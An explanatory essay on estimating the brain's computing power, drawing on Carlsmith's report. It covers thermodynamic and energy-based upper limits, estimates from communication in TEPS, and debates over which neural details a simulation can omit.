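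## What limits do the brain's energy and wiring set?

The limit method uses the brain's energy use to set an upper limit on the computing power needed. It does not require a model of what neurons do or a machine that already does part of their work.

Some physical limits are too high to rule out any of the estimates of the brain's computing power. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could perform at most 5×10⁵⁰ operations per second, and the brain is only about one and a half times as heavy and as large. The energy needed to erase information sets a much lower limit.

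### The energy needed to erase a bit

Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell had two possible states and now has one. In thermodynamics, a system's entropy is Boltzmann's constant, k, times the natural logarithm of the number of states it could be in, so the cell's entropy has fallen by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Releasing an amount of heat Q into surroundings at absolute temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. The heat released must therefore be at least:

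Q = kT ln 2

This is Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Some have disputed it, but Carlsmith's understanding is that experts widely accept it. Bérut and colleagues tested it in 2012 with a microscopic particle that stored one bit by resting in either of two positions. When they erased the bit slowly, the heat released approached the limit.

The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin. Since it has to get rid of its heat through the blood and skull, a cold room makes no difference. The minimum energy per bit is then:

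1.38×10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3×10⁻²¹ joules

Most estimates of the brain's power are between 10 and 20 watts. At 20 watts, the number of bits it can erase per second is at most:

20 ÷ (3×10⁻²¹) ≈ 7×10²¹

This is generous, because perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to maintenance rather than signalling. But allowing for that would change the result by less than a factor of two.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, gives a higher limit of 1.6×10²² per second. He divides the same 20 watts by 1.3×10⁻²¹ joules, which is too small for body temperature. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives 2.968×10⁻²¹ joules, which agrees with the calculation above. Sandberg may have used the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, since the formula then gives his value.

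### How many erasures are in a FLOP?

A computer erases information whenever different inputs lead to the same output. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of the other three pairs of inputs, and you can't tell which from the output alone. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), most processors discard many bits in each clock cycle, up to one per gate.

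A FLOP turns two numbers into one. If each number has n bits and the computer saves neither, it erases at least n bits. The intermediate steps usually erase more. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives n log n bits as a more realistic figure. Hänninen and colleagues estimated in 2011 that the most efficient of the digital multiplication circuits they compared erases 8n² bits. Actual chips erase roughly one bit each time a transistor switches. The table divides the brain's 7×10²¹ erasures per second by each of these figures, using base 2 for the logarithm.

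| Operation | Bits erased | Maximum FLOP/s on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, minimum without saving an input | 8 | 9×10²⁰ |
| 8-bit, n log n | 24 | 3×10²⁰ |
| 8-bit multiplication, 8n² | 512 | 10¹⁹ |
| 8-bit multiplication, one bit for each of 3,000 transistors | 3,000 | 2×10¹⁸ |
| 32-bit multiplication, one bit for each of 20,000 transistors | 20,000 | 3×10¹⁷ |

The last figure is only about three times the top of Carlsmith's range for the mechanistic method. But these limits are for a conventional computer running on the brain's power at the brain's temperature. They apply to the brain only if its operations erase as many bits as a computer's do, which we have no reason to assume. An analog circuit, which represents numbers as continuous currents, can multiply two 8-bit numbers with 4 to 8 transistors, instead of the 3,000 a digital circuit uses.

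A computation doesn't have to erase anything. If a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the total, 81, it can't recover the two numbers. If it keeps the 58 as well, it can subtract to find the 23, so it has lost no information and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy. Any computation can work this way, using only steps whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. The leftover numbers pile up, but the computer can clear them by running the steps backwards after copying out the answer. As Carlsmith understands it, this reversible computing would need only modestly more time and memory, although there is some dispute about the erasures involved in repeatedly reading inputs and writing outputs.

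To get a ceiling on the FLOP/s required, we also need to assume that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation. If both assumptions are true, 7×10²¹ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain.

The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, whom Carlsmith consulted, seemed to expect both to hold. Kaplan said that computing systems generally don't do many complicated things with a bit before erasing it. Riedel pointed out that perception involves throwing information away. When a rock flies towards your head, trillions of photons reach your eyes, which the brain has to reduce to a decision to dodge left or right. Many neuron models also erase information, because the voltage resets after each spike and no longer reflects the inputs that caused the spike.

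Christiano was less convinced that erasing bits is the natural way to compute. If evolution had found useful reversible mechanisms early on, brains might have relied on them from the start. Looking at the software people write can't rule this out, because they write it for machines that erase bits freely.

### How far above the minimum the brain works

A better reason to doubt that the brain computes reversibly is that it uses so much energy on each step. Reversible computing saves energy only if the hardware loses almost none in other ways. Michael Frank, who works on reversible hardware, has said that such hardware would make today's best devices look as crude as stone tablets. A V100 processor uses about a billion times the Landauer minimum for each FLOP, so changing its arithmetic to avoid erasures would save almost no energy.

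The brain's signalling also uses far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998, from measurements of the blowfly's retina, that cells and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times that minimum for each bit of information. A spike, which may carry a single bit, uses even more. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* puts the energy of one spike at 23 trillionths of a joule, enough to erase nearly 8 billion bits at the thermodynamic minimum. Moving one ion across the membrane takes about as much energy as erasing six bits.

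Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion by asking how quickly a network of neurons loses information about its earlier state. In a simple neuron model that Monteforte and Wolf studied in 2010, the network lost about one bit per neuron for each spike. At one spike per second, 10¹¹ neurons would lose 10¹¹ bits per second. Erasing bits at that rate takes at least about 3×10⁻¹⁰ watts, roughly eleven orders of magnitude less than the brain uses. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound, and it rests on a model that leaves out most of what happens inside a neuron.

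Some processes in cells come close to the Landauer limit. Kempes and colleagues estimated in 2017 that cells use only about ten times this minimum energy for each amino acid they add to a protein. So we can't rule out that the brain does some highly efficient computation where nobody has looked, and Frank thinks nearly reversible processes might play a part. But such computation would have to take place in warm tissue that relies on diffusion and has to amplify its signals above the noise, all of which wastes energy.

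ATP, the fuel molecule in Lennie's calculation, gives a lower ceiling. Breaking down one molecule releases about 25 kT, or 36 times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. The brain uses at most about 2×10²⁰ ATP molecules per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. If so, 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's useful computation.

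Christiano's argument no longer depends on Landauer's principle, because it compares the brain's energy use directly with the number of FLOP. Carlsmith says the same of all the arguments from hardware, which he finds the most persuasive. He thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7×10²¹ FLOP/s, and suspects that even 10²⁰ FLOP/s is more than enough, but he relies on the judgement of the experts he consulted as much as on physics. The physicist David Wolpert told him that calculating the erasure limit rigorously would be a large research project, and expected the method to overestimate the brain's computation substantially.

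Most estimates from counting synapses, neurons and parts of the brain are thousands of times below the ceiling, so the limit method doesn't help choose between them, but it does count against the highest estimates. Simulating every neuron with a detailed biophysical model would take about 10²⁴ FLOP/s by Carlsmith's loose estimate, over a hundred times the maximum number of bits the brain can erase per second. If the two claims about erasures and FLOP are right, most of that arithmetic is unnecessary for reproducing what the brain does.

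Sandberg's example is closer to the limit. If each of the brain's 8×10¹⁴ synapses needed its own Hodgkin-Huxley model, the total would be about 10²¹ FLOP/s. With the corrected energy per bit, 20 watts would allow only about seven bit erasures per FLOP, so a conventional computer using that much power couldn't run these models even with 8-bit numbers.

### Is the brain close to its physical limits?

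The more computation we assume the brain does, the more efficient it looks. Ma and Guo start from their maximum of 6.24×10¹⁸ FLOP/s, assume that each operation erases 128 bits, and calculate that the brain needs at least 2.37 watts. They estimate that it actually uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, only 1.26 times the minimum. But if the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.0004 watts, and the brain uses about 8,000 times that. The physicist Lawrence Krauss made the same kind of assumption in 2015 when he claimed that a computer with the capacity of the human mind would use over 10 terawatts, and Sandberg replied that this method can produce any answer you like.

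Jacob Cannell makes a more careful case in *Brain Efficiency*, a long post on the forum LessWrong. According to the notice of a prize contest about the post, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, he claims that the brain can't improve on its combination of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, and that the obstacle is physical. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had said that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Cannell thinks this compares the brain with the wrong limit, for three reasons:

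- Erasing a bit reliably takes about 50 times the Landauer minimum.
- A synapse performs an analog multiplication and addition, which takes far more energy than switching one bit.
- Most of the energy in any such system goes on moving information along wires.

Levy and Calvert's 2021 estimates support his point about wires. They estimated that the human cortex uses about 3.5 watts for long-distance communication and only 0.1 watts for computation, a ratio of 35 to 1. The ratio depends on their choice to count spikes and neurotransmitter release as communication.

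The main published reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, argues that Cannell's analysis of energy efficiency is flawed, and questions both the factor of 50 and his source for it. Cannell answers that he cited several sources, including Landauer, who analysed different ways a stored bit can go wrong. A stable memory needs a high energy barrier between its two states, but it isn't obvious that a device has to lose that much energy each time it erases a bit. If it can recover most of the energy, reliability raises the minimum by much less.

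Critics also object that the brain pumps thousands of ions and neurotransmitter molecules back and forth to transmit one spike. They see no reason why a synapse should need so many, even if it does something complicated.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gap Cannell's first two points could explain. The physicist Karlheinz Meier estimated that transmitting one spike across a synapse takes about 10⁻¹⁴ joules, some 3 million times the Landauer minimum for one bit, which is close to Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude. Suppose the synapse performs the equivalent of a 5-bit digital multiplication, which erases 200 bits by the 8n² formula, and each erasure takes 50 times the minimum. The synapse then uses about 300 times the energy the multiplication requires. The wires would have to account for that remaining factor of 300, and an analog multiplication might need much less energy than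 the digital one assumed here.

Cannell's critics also argue that even if he is right, the brain could be as efficient as its biology permits without being close to the limits for a machine. For example, the brain might be no smaller because a smaller one would be hard to keep cool, but a computer can use cooling systems that no animal has.

The dispute matters for forecasts of how far machines will surpass the brain. Cannell argues that if the brain is near the practical limits, matching it would use up most of the possible improvement in hardware, and later progress would be slower. The dispute matters much less for estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain. If Cannell's critics are right, the brain wastes most of its energy and performs far fewer operations than Landauer's principle allows. If he is right about reliable erasure, the upper limit falls from 7×10²¹ to about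 10²⁰ operations per second. He has used his argument to claim that the brain can't be doing many more FLOP/s than a current graphics processor.

### Estimating computation from communication

Another way to estimate the brain's computing power is from the energy it uses to move signals, as Merkle did in 1989. Many axons have an insulating sheath with regular gaps, where the axon renews the signal before it jumps to the next gap. As Sandberg recounts, Merkle assumed each jump uses 5×10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10 watts would power 2×10¹⁵ jumps per second. He judged this to be about the number of synaptic operations per second, and his final range was 10¹³ to 10¹⁶.

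The communication method estimates the brain's computation by comparing its internal communication with a computer's. A computer needs a balance between communication and computation, because its processors sit idle if there is too little communication, and more communication is of little use if there are too few processors. If the brain strikes a similar balance, we can infer its computation from its measured communication. Carlsmith thinks the method is worth developing but didn't check its estimates.

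AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, first published in 2015, measures communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The unit comes from a benchmark in which a supercomputer searches a large random network, following every link from one point to the next. For the brain, AI Impacts treats each neuron as a point and each synapse as a link, and counts a traversed edge whenever a spike arrives at a synapse:

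1.8 to 3.2×10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second ≈ 1.8×10¹³ to 6.4×10¹⁴ TEPS

AI Impacts argues that communication is easier to measure than computation, because spikes carry most of the brain's long-distance messages and it is fairly clear how much information they contain. It also estimates that the brain uses at least 10% of its energy for communication, which suggests that communication had evolutionary value.

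In late 2014, the fastest computer on the benchmark was Sequoia, which reached 2.3×10¹³ TEPS, just above the bottom of the range. In a more recent ranking by Graph500, which runs the benchmark, eight machines are above the bottom of the range and none reaches the top. Fugaku is first, with 2×10¹⁴ TEPS.

AI Impacts put the ratio in supercomputers at about 1.7 billion TEPS for each teraFLOP/s, or trillion FLOP/s. Dividing the brain's TEPS by this ratio gives:

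1.8×10¹³ ÷ (1.7×10⁹) ≈ 10⁴ teraFLOP/s = 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

6.4×10¹⁴ ÷ (1.7×10⁹) ≈ 4×10⁵ teraFLOP/s = 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s

But the ratio varies greatly between computers. Fugaku, at 4×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, has a ratio of about 0.5 billion. The second-ranked machine has 512 units containing Nvidia's H100 processors, which are common in AI. If each unit has the usual eight processors, and each processor peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in low-precision arithmetic, the ratio is only 0.03 billion. The table shows what each ratio would imply about the brain.

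| Source of the ratio | Billion TEPS per teraFLOP/s | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' comparison | 1.7 | 10¹⁶ to 4×10¹⁷ |
| Fugaku | 0.5 | 4×10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| H100 cluster | 0.03 | 6×10¹⁷ to 2×10¹⁹ |

The brain is the same in every row, so the differences between rows come from the machines. Part of the difference comes from the precision of the arithmetic, and part from engineers building AI processors to do as much arithmetic as possible on each number they fetch. Engineers chose the balance between arithmetic and data movement to suit the programs they wanted to run and the prices of chips and cables. The brain evolved under different constraints, so there is no particular reason for its balance to match that of any machine on the list.

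The benchmark's network also differs from the brain's. Each point in it has about 32 links, while AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 synapses, counting both incoming and outgoing ones. The benchmark places its links at random, which makes them hard to follow, whereas many of the brain's connections are probably local. AI Impacts doesn't expect these differences to change the difficulty much. The estimate also ignores communication inside each neuron.

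AI Impacts calls its TEPS figure relatively independent of estimates based on computation, but the mechanistic method also begins by multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate. The two differ only in the last step, where they convert the result to FLOP/s. A ratio of 1.7 billion TEPS per teraFLOP/s implies about 600 FLOP for each spike at a synapse, and the H100 cluster's ratio implies about 32,000. Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 FLOP for transmitting a spike is at least based on what a synapse does. The TEPS figure is more useful without converting it to FLOP/s, as a rough measure of how many messages per second a computer must be able to pass if it simulates the brain's spikes one by one.

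### Ten bits per second

Someone might instead conclude from people's low information output that the brain needs very little computing power. ZME Science reports that Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister reviewed a century of experiments on reaction times, typing and other tasks, and found that people think and act at about 10 bits per second. Even at their best, people don't seem to exceed 10 to 50 bits per second. A fast typist, for example, produces about ten characters per second, and each adds only about one bit because English is so predictable.

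This argument has the same weakness for a whole person as for a single neuron, since a few bits can require an enormous calculation. At 10 bits per second, it would take 80 seconds to read out the 800-bit number RSA-240 and another 80 seconds to write down its two prime factors. Finding those factors takes 900 years of processor time, or nearly 3×10²⁰ operations if each processor core performs 10¹⁰ operations per second. A machine that delivered such answers at 10 bits per second would need over 10¹⁸ operations per second. The reverse task, multiplying the factors to get RSA-240, has the same input and output swapped, but takes a computer only about fifty machine multiplications.

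Factoring also shows why the number of erasures is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty. A product of two primes has only one pair of prime factors, so a reversible computer could in principle find them without erasing anything.

More ordinary tasks have the same feature. A chess position might allow about 30 legal moves, so choosing one conveys only about 5 bits, or 0.03 bits per second over three minutes. Deep Blue used the equivalent of 3 million MIPS to choose such moves.

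A small flow of information limits the computation needed if the input is short enough for a machine to store an answer for every possibility. There are only 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs, but there are about 10²⁴⁰ possible 800-bit inputs, which is too many to store, and a person's next action can depend on years of experience.

The 10 bits also describe only behaviour. The senses take in vastly more, and a large part of the brain's work is selecting the little that matters. Sandberg thinks an artificial system might avoid much of this work by using higher-level representations directly instead of imitating billions of neurons firing. It could then need far less computing power than the brain's physical activity suggests, but he doesn't think we can say how much less until we understand intelligence.

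## How can anyone tell which details may be left out?

Every estimate so far assumes that much of what happens in the brain makes no difference to what the brain can do. Including irrelevant processes makes an estimate too high, while leaving out something the brain needs makes it too low, and a machine built with only that much computing power will fail at some of the brain's tasks.

Carlsmith shows how large the second error can be by applying the mechanistic method to a computer chip. A V100 has about 2×10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might allow one FLOP for each transistor at each tick:

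2×10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 2×10¹⁹ FLOP/s

The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so this estimate is 200,000 times too high. One multiplication uses thousands of transistors, and many other transistors only store or move data. If neurons or synapses are more like transistors than like arithmetic units, the estimates that count them could be far too high. But Carlsmith warns that they could also be too low, because nobody has shown that models at that level of detail could do the brain's tasks.

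### Counting only what leaves the cell

Carlsmith decides what to include by looking at the signals that pass between cells. A process inside a cell can affect behaviour only if it changes what the cell sends to others. So if a model cell responded to signals exactly as the real one does, the rest of the brain would work as before. Replacing every cell in this way would preserve everything the brain can do, however much of the cells' inner workings the models left out.

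This criterion is hard to dispute, but it excludes less than it seems to. The network that took 2×10¹⁰ FLOP/s to imitate one cortical neuron meets it, since the network predicts only the cell's voltage and spikes. Chemistry inside the cell also counts if it helps determine those spikes, even if the effect comes hours later through a change in gene activity. Nearly every process that keeps a cell alive affects its signals in some sense, because a dead cell sends none. A modeller can treat the energy supply as constant only if it stays steady enough not to alter the signals.

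Anyone making an estimate also has to decide what counts as a signal. Most estimates count only whether a neuron spikes. But the amount of neurotransmitter a neuron releases can also depend on the height and duration of the spike, and on voltage changes too small to cause one. Some neurons in early sensory systems release neurotransmitter continuously, in amounts that depend on their voltage. Carlsmith looked into these effects only briefly, and left them out mainly because neuroscientists don't seem to treat them as central.

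Blood flow increases where neurons are active, and Moore and Cao proposed in 2008 that it also helps process information, for example by carrying chemical messengers or changing the temperature of synapses. Stephen Larson, who works on a simulation of a worm, told Carlsmith that researchers generally regard blood flow as a by-product, like the heat from a processor. They may well be right, but using the signalling criterion to decide whether blood flow can be left out requires evidence about what it does.

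### When levels of description separate

Sandberg and Bostrom rely on a more general idea they call scale separation. If two sets of processes differ enough in size, speed or energy, the larger or slower set may depend on the other only through a few summary quantities. In a computer, the exact currents don't matter as long as each voltage is clearly high or low, so a program can emulate the machine using only ones and zeros. Turbulent fluids lack this separation. Their small eddies affect the large ones, so a simulation that ignores the small ones gives inaccurate results.

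Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one gap of this kind, somewhere between its atoms and the whole organ. It might be at the synapse, where a modeller could replace the chemistry with its effect on signals and synaptic strength. It might also be lower down, so that a model could track the concentrations of chemicals but not single molecules. They say that emulation depends on this assumption, and they leave it to experiments to find where the gap is.

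A program might even be able to leave out individual neurons. Wärnberg and Kumar suggested in 2017 that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) gives an artificial example, a network of 5,000 units whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. Analyzing the network's spontaneous activity could recover both the number of dimensions and how activity changed within them. If the brain worked like this, a program might track about ten variables instead of thousands of neurons, and the estimates based on counting would be much too high. Carlsmith says he would put this possibility at the top of his list for further work.

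But the recordings behind this idea mostly come from animals doing very simple tasks. A network may need only a few patterns of activity to choose between two levers, but many more to do everything an animal does in a lifetime.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) also doubt the comparison with physics that often supports such hopes. Temperature can summarise the state of a gas because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. But each neuron may be unique, with a memory that effectively goes back to the animal's birth. This is a strong objection to averaging over neurons, because the average could erase what the brain has learned. It is a weaker objection to simplifying the chemistry inside a synapse, where molecules of the same kind are interchangeable.

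### Noise

Several of Carlsmith's experts thought that noise limits how much detail can matter. Ion channels open and close partly at random, and according to a 2013 paper by Sandberg, this can shift spike timing by milliseconds. If the brain works well despite this noise, a model with errors of the same size should work too. A program would then not need to calculate spike times to the microsecond or store voltages to ten decimal places.

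The difficulty is that a group of noisy parts can be much more precise than any one of them. If 10,000 neurons each signal the time of an event with an independent random error of one millisecond, the error in their average is:

1 ms ÷ √10,000 = 0.01 ms

Some neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than 0.01 milliseconds, although their spikes last about a millisecond. Averaging would reduce a model's errors in the same way if they were random and independent. But if the model's simplifications made every neuron fire slightly late, averaging wouldn't remove the error.

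Noise limits the precision of each quantity, but not the number of quantities. A cell's output could depend on a million imprecise chemical reactions. Carlsmith did not see how to turn the noise argument into a limit on FLOP/s and did not try.

### Hanson's argument from signal processing

The economist Robin Hanson argues that most of the brain's physical detail is probably irrelevant because the brain's function is to process signals. A signal processor has to maintain a particular relation between its inputs and outputs while its temperature, energy supply and surroundings vary, so those variations must have little effect on its signals. In *Reply to Jones on Ems* (an em is an emulated brain), he concludes that the variables carrying the signals are typically a tiny fraction of all the system's variables. To copy the system, engineers need to find those variables and work out how each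 part turns inputs into outputs.

Hanson's main evidence was artificial ears, which 200,000 people then had. Lee's *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* quotes his point that these devices don't need to simulate the tissue they replace in anything like the way forecasters simulate the weather. Hanson expected artificial eyes to prove the same point soon. The retinal implants that Meister described in 2019 did not, although Meister blamed the connection to the nerve more than the computation. Ears and eyes are also unusually favourable examples, because researchers know what they are for and can measure their inputs and outputs.

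The effects of drugs on the brain give the argument some support. Many drugs interfere with neurotransmitters, yet people can do most ordinary work after a moderate dose. This suggests that the brain's abilities don't depend on exact chemical levels, though it doesn't show how many chemicals a model has to include.

Lee, a journalist, objected that one computer can emulate another only because people designed them. In a passage Hanson quotes in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, Lee says a computer's designers wrote a specification of which details matter and which an emulator can ignore. Nobody has such a specification for the brain. Hanson can reply that any working signal processor must keep its signals separate, whether or not someone designed it. Even if he is right, engineers still have to find the signals without a specification, and there may be a great many of them.

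Econlib (2012) objects on a more basic level that Hanson's theories of the mind as a signal processor are "eccentric tautologies". If calling the brain a signal processor means only that it turns inputs into outputs, this implies nothing about its internal complexity. The argument depends on the stronger claim that the brain uses few of its physical variables to do so, which is the point in dispute.

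### A formal test

Researchers who study cause and effect have defined precisely when a simple model is faithful to a detailed one. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern compare what happens in the two models after an intervention, which means forcing some variable to take a chosen value. You can intervene on the detailed model, let it run, and then simplify the result. Or you can simplify first, make the corresponding intervention on the simple model, and let that run. The simple model is faithful if both routes always lead to the same place:

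simplify(detailed model after intervention) = simple model after simplified intervention

A small circuit shows how this works. Suppose an input of 0 or 1 travels along three wires. One output takes whichever value most of the wires carry, and another copies wire 1 alone. The proposed simple model replaces the three wires with a single variable, X, equal to the majority value, and predicts that both outputs equal X. Forcing one wire to 0 doesn't determine the majority, so it corresponds to leaving X alone. Forcing two wires to 0 corresponds to setting X to 0. With an input of 1, the results are:

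| Intervention | Wires 1, 2, 3 | Majority output | Output from wire 1 | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wire 1 forced to 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wires 1 and 2 forced to 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wires 2 and 3 forced to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The simple model always predicts the majority output correctly, so it is a faithful simplification of that part of the circuit. It gets the other output wrong in the second and fourth rows. Watching the circuit run undisturbed wouldn't reveal this error, because the wires would always carry the same value. For the same reason, recordings of neurons that always fire together can't show that one number is enough to represent them. Another cell might respond to just one of those neurons, and the difference would appear only when that neuron fired differently from the others.

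Which details may be left out also depends on which interventions we care about. If nobody ever cuts a wire, the simple model works for both outputs. In a brain, neurons and synapses fail at random all the time, so a model has to work under at least the disturbances that occur naturally.

Any usable model of the brain would be inexact. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extends the definition of causal abstraction to simple models that are only approximately right. Atticus Geiger and colleagues have applied the idea to trained neural networks. They run a network on one input, replace part of its internal activity with the activity that another input produces, and check whether the output changes as a simpler model predicts.

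A program can fail this test and still perform the brain's tasks, because it may reach the right outputs by different internal steps. The test is still useful because nobody can try every input, and a model whose internal causes match the brain's is more likely to handle untried ones. The main obstacle is carrying out the test on living tissue, since researchers can't control or record all the synapses of even one neuron at once. They also have to think of a simplification before they can test it.

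### Reasons to keep the detail

Engineers keep a machine's layers separate so that they can change one without disturbing the rest. De Schutter argues that the brain, which evolved, is different. Evolution works by adding complexity, and natural selection can favour any useful side effect of a process, even one a designer would avoid. The brain may well depend on details that look irrelevant. Rosa Cao, another of Carlsmith's experts, pointed out that digital computers gain their speed and reliability by ignoring most of what happens physically inside them. The brain may use some of the physical processes that a computer ignores, and simulating these could take a lot of arithmetic.

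Two other experts, a physicist and a neuroscientist, used evolution to argue the opposite. The first neurons probably did simple jobs, such as triggering a movement in response to a touch. Human neurons don't look very different from those of simple animals, so evolution probably produced intelligence by combining simple parts in new ways, not by adding elaborate computation inside each cell. Carlsmith found this interesting but did not investigate it. Without measurements of what neurons do, evolutionary history supports either conclusion about equally well.

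Marder's more practical objection is that you have to know what a circuit is doing to know which details matter, and for most of the brain nobody knows this. In the crab circuit she studies, some of the cells' mechanisms help the circuit change smoothly between modes of operation, and most computational models fail to reproduce these changes. An experimenter who studied the circuit in only one mode could easily conclude that those mechanisms did nothing.

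Larson suspects that the record of successful simple models is misleading, because researchers publish the cases where such models work and leave out the systems that simple models have failed to explain. Most of the successes involve circuits close to the senses or muscles, where inputs and outputs are easier to measure. Carlsmith suggests that circuits deeper in the brain may therefore be harder to study without being harder to model. If so, the lack of successes there wouldn't show that simple models fail, but the known successes would still come from an unrepresentative part of the brain.

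### Where the burden of proof lies

Carlsmith noticed that his experts' conclusions depended heavily on what they assumed before looking at the evidence. Some, like Meister, began with simple models that had already worked and asked for a good reason to add anything, while others began with the cell's full complexity and asked for proof that a simplification preserved everything important. Larson advised using the most conservative estimate of computing power until someone knows how much can be simplified.

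Weak evidence won't make the two groups agree. Suppose one neuroscientist thinks there is an 80% chance that simple neuron models are enough, and another thinks there is a 20% chance. Both then read about a simple model that succeeded, and this result is three times as likely if simple models are enough in general as it is if they aren't. The first neuroscientist's odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or 92%, and the second's rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43%. To bring the second to 90%, the result would have to be 36 times as likely if simple models are enough. If Larson is right about which results get published, the true factor may be less than three.

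Whether a high or a low estimate is more cautious depends on its purpose. Someone buying a computer to emulate a brain should assume a high requirement, to avoid having too little power. For someone worried that advanced AI could arrive early, the greater risk is an overestimate, because it would make the necessary hardware seem further away than it is.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between how to do neuroscience and how to bet on what it will find. De Schutter thinks researchers should study the brain's mechanisms in detail, and that this may eventually reveal what they can simplify. A person could accept that advice and still bet that most of the mechanisms will prove unnecessary. Many experts told Carlsmith that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, can come from gut feeling, the tradition in which a researcher trained, or a desire for one's own research to be important.

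### Understanding a microprocessor

If the disagreement comes from ignorance, better data might end it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this idea on the 6502, a chip they could know everything about. It was used in early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip's surface and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors. A simulation built from those connections could run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall while recording the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

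Jonas and Kording then studied the chip with standard methods from neuroscience. An analysis of its wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. They also removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference to the games, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needs and the others don't, but a careless researcher might have concluded that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

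The same experiment shows why it is hard to identify idle parts. Almost 45% of the transistors seemed unnecessary for three games, but another program might depend on them. The chip also might not work with all 1,565 removed together, even though it worked with any one of them removed.

Jonas and Kording were looking for the description that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic, and stores the result. Their methods found structure in the data but did not produce this description, so Jonas and Kording concluded that more data alone may not lead neuroscientists to understand the brain.

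The comparison is imperfect, because a chip has no randomness and little of the brain's redundancy, and Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the games were a crude way to probe the chip. Removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. But in most respects the chip should have been easier to study than the brain, since it is small and has one kind of part, and researchers can run any experiment on it.

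Their results also illustrate Sandberg and Bostrom's point that copying a system doesn't require explaining it. The simulation worked because its builders had the complete wiring diagram and knew how a transistor responds to its inputs. They didn't need to know what an instruction was. Hanson expects something similar for the brain. When Horgan asked him in *When Simulations Replace Reality* how engineers could emulate something that scientists can't explain, he answered that they need to understand only how each type of cell processes signals.

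But copying without understanding takes much more computing power. Carlsmith cites a transistor-level simulation of the 6502 microprocessor that ran at about a thousandth of the chip's original speed, on a computer whose clock was about a thousand times faster. It therefore used about a million clock ticks for each tick of the original chip. Someone who knew what the chip's instructions did could have programmed the computer to carry them out directly, without simulating the transistors. A cell-by-cell simulation of the brain might waste computing power on a similar scale, and we couldn't tell how much until we understood the brain well enough to avoid the waste.

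### Understanding how a system learns

Even the engineer's kind of explanation may not exist for a brain. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a neural network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its knowledge is spread over millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and repeat any experiment, but they can't explain how the network distinguishes cats from dogs well enough for someone to write the program by hand.

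Lillicrap and Kording think the reason is that much knowledge can't be compressed. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable noughts and crosses, although 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. Researchers had trouble compressing networks trained on ImageNet to fewer than about 100,000 parameters, and people can't make sense of the compressed versions. An adult knows, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. You can't work out such facts from a short principle, so a system has to get them from the world and store them.

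The brain's learning rules and basic anatomy could be much simpler than what it learns, because they come from the genome, which holds at most 6×10⁹ bits. Bartol and colleagues estimated that a synapse can store 4.7 bits, so 10¹⁴ synapses could store nearly 5×10¹⁴ bits, about 80,000 times as much as the genome. Genes therefore can't specify every synapse individually. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should focus on how the brain develops and learns rather than try to interpret everything it has learned.

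Their conclusion doesn't imply that the brain needs a lot of computing power. A weight that nobody can interpret still takes only one multiplication and one addition to use. But if the learned connections have no compact explanation, we can't use one to decide which connections to leave out.

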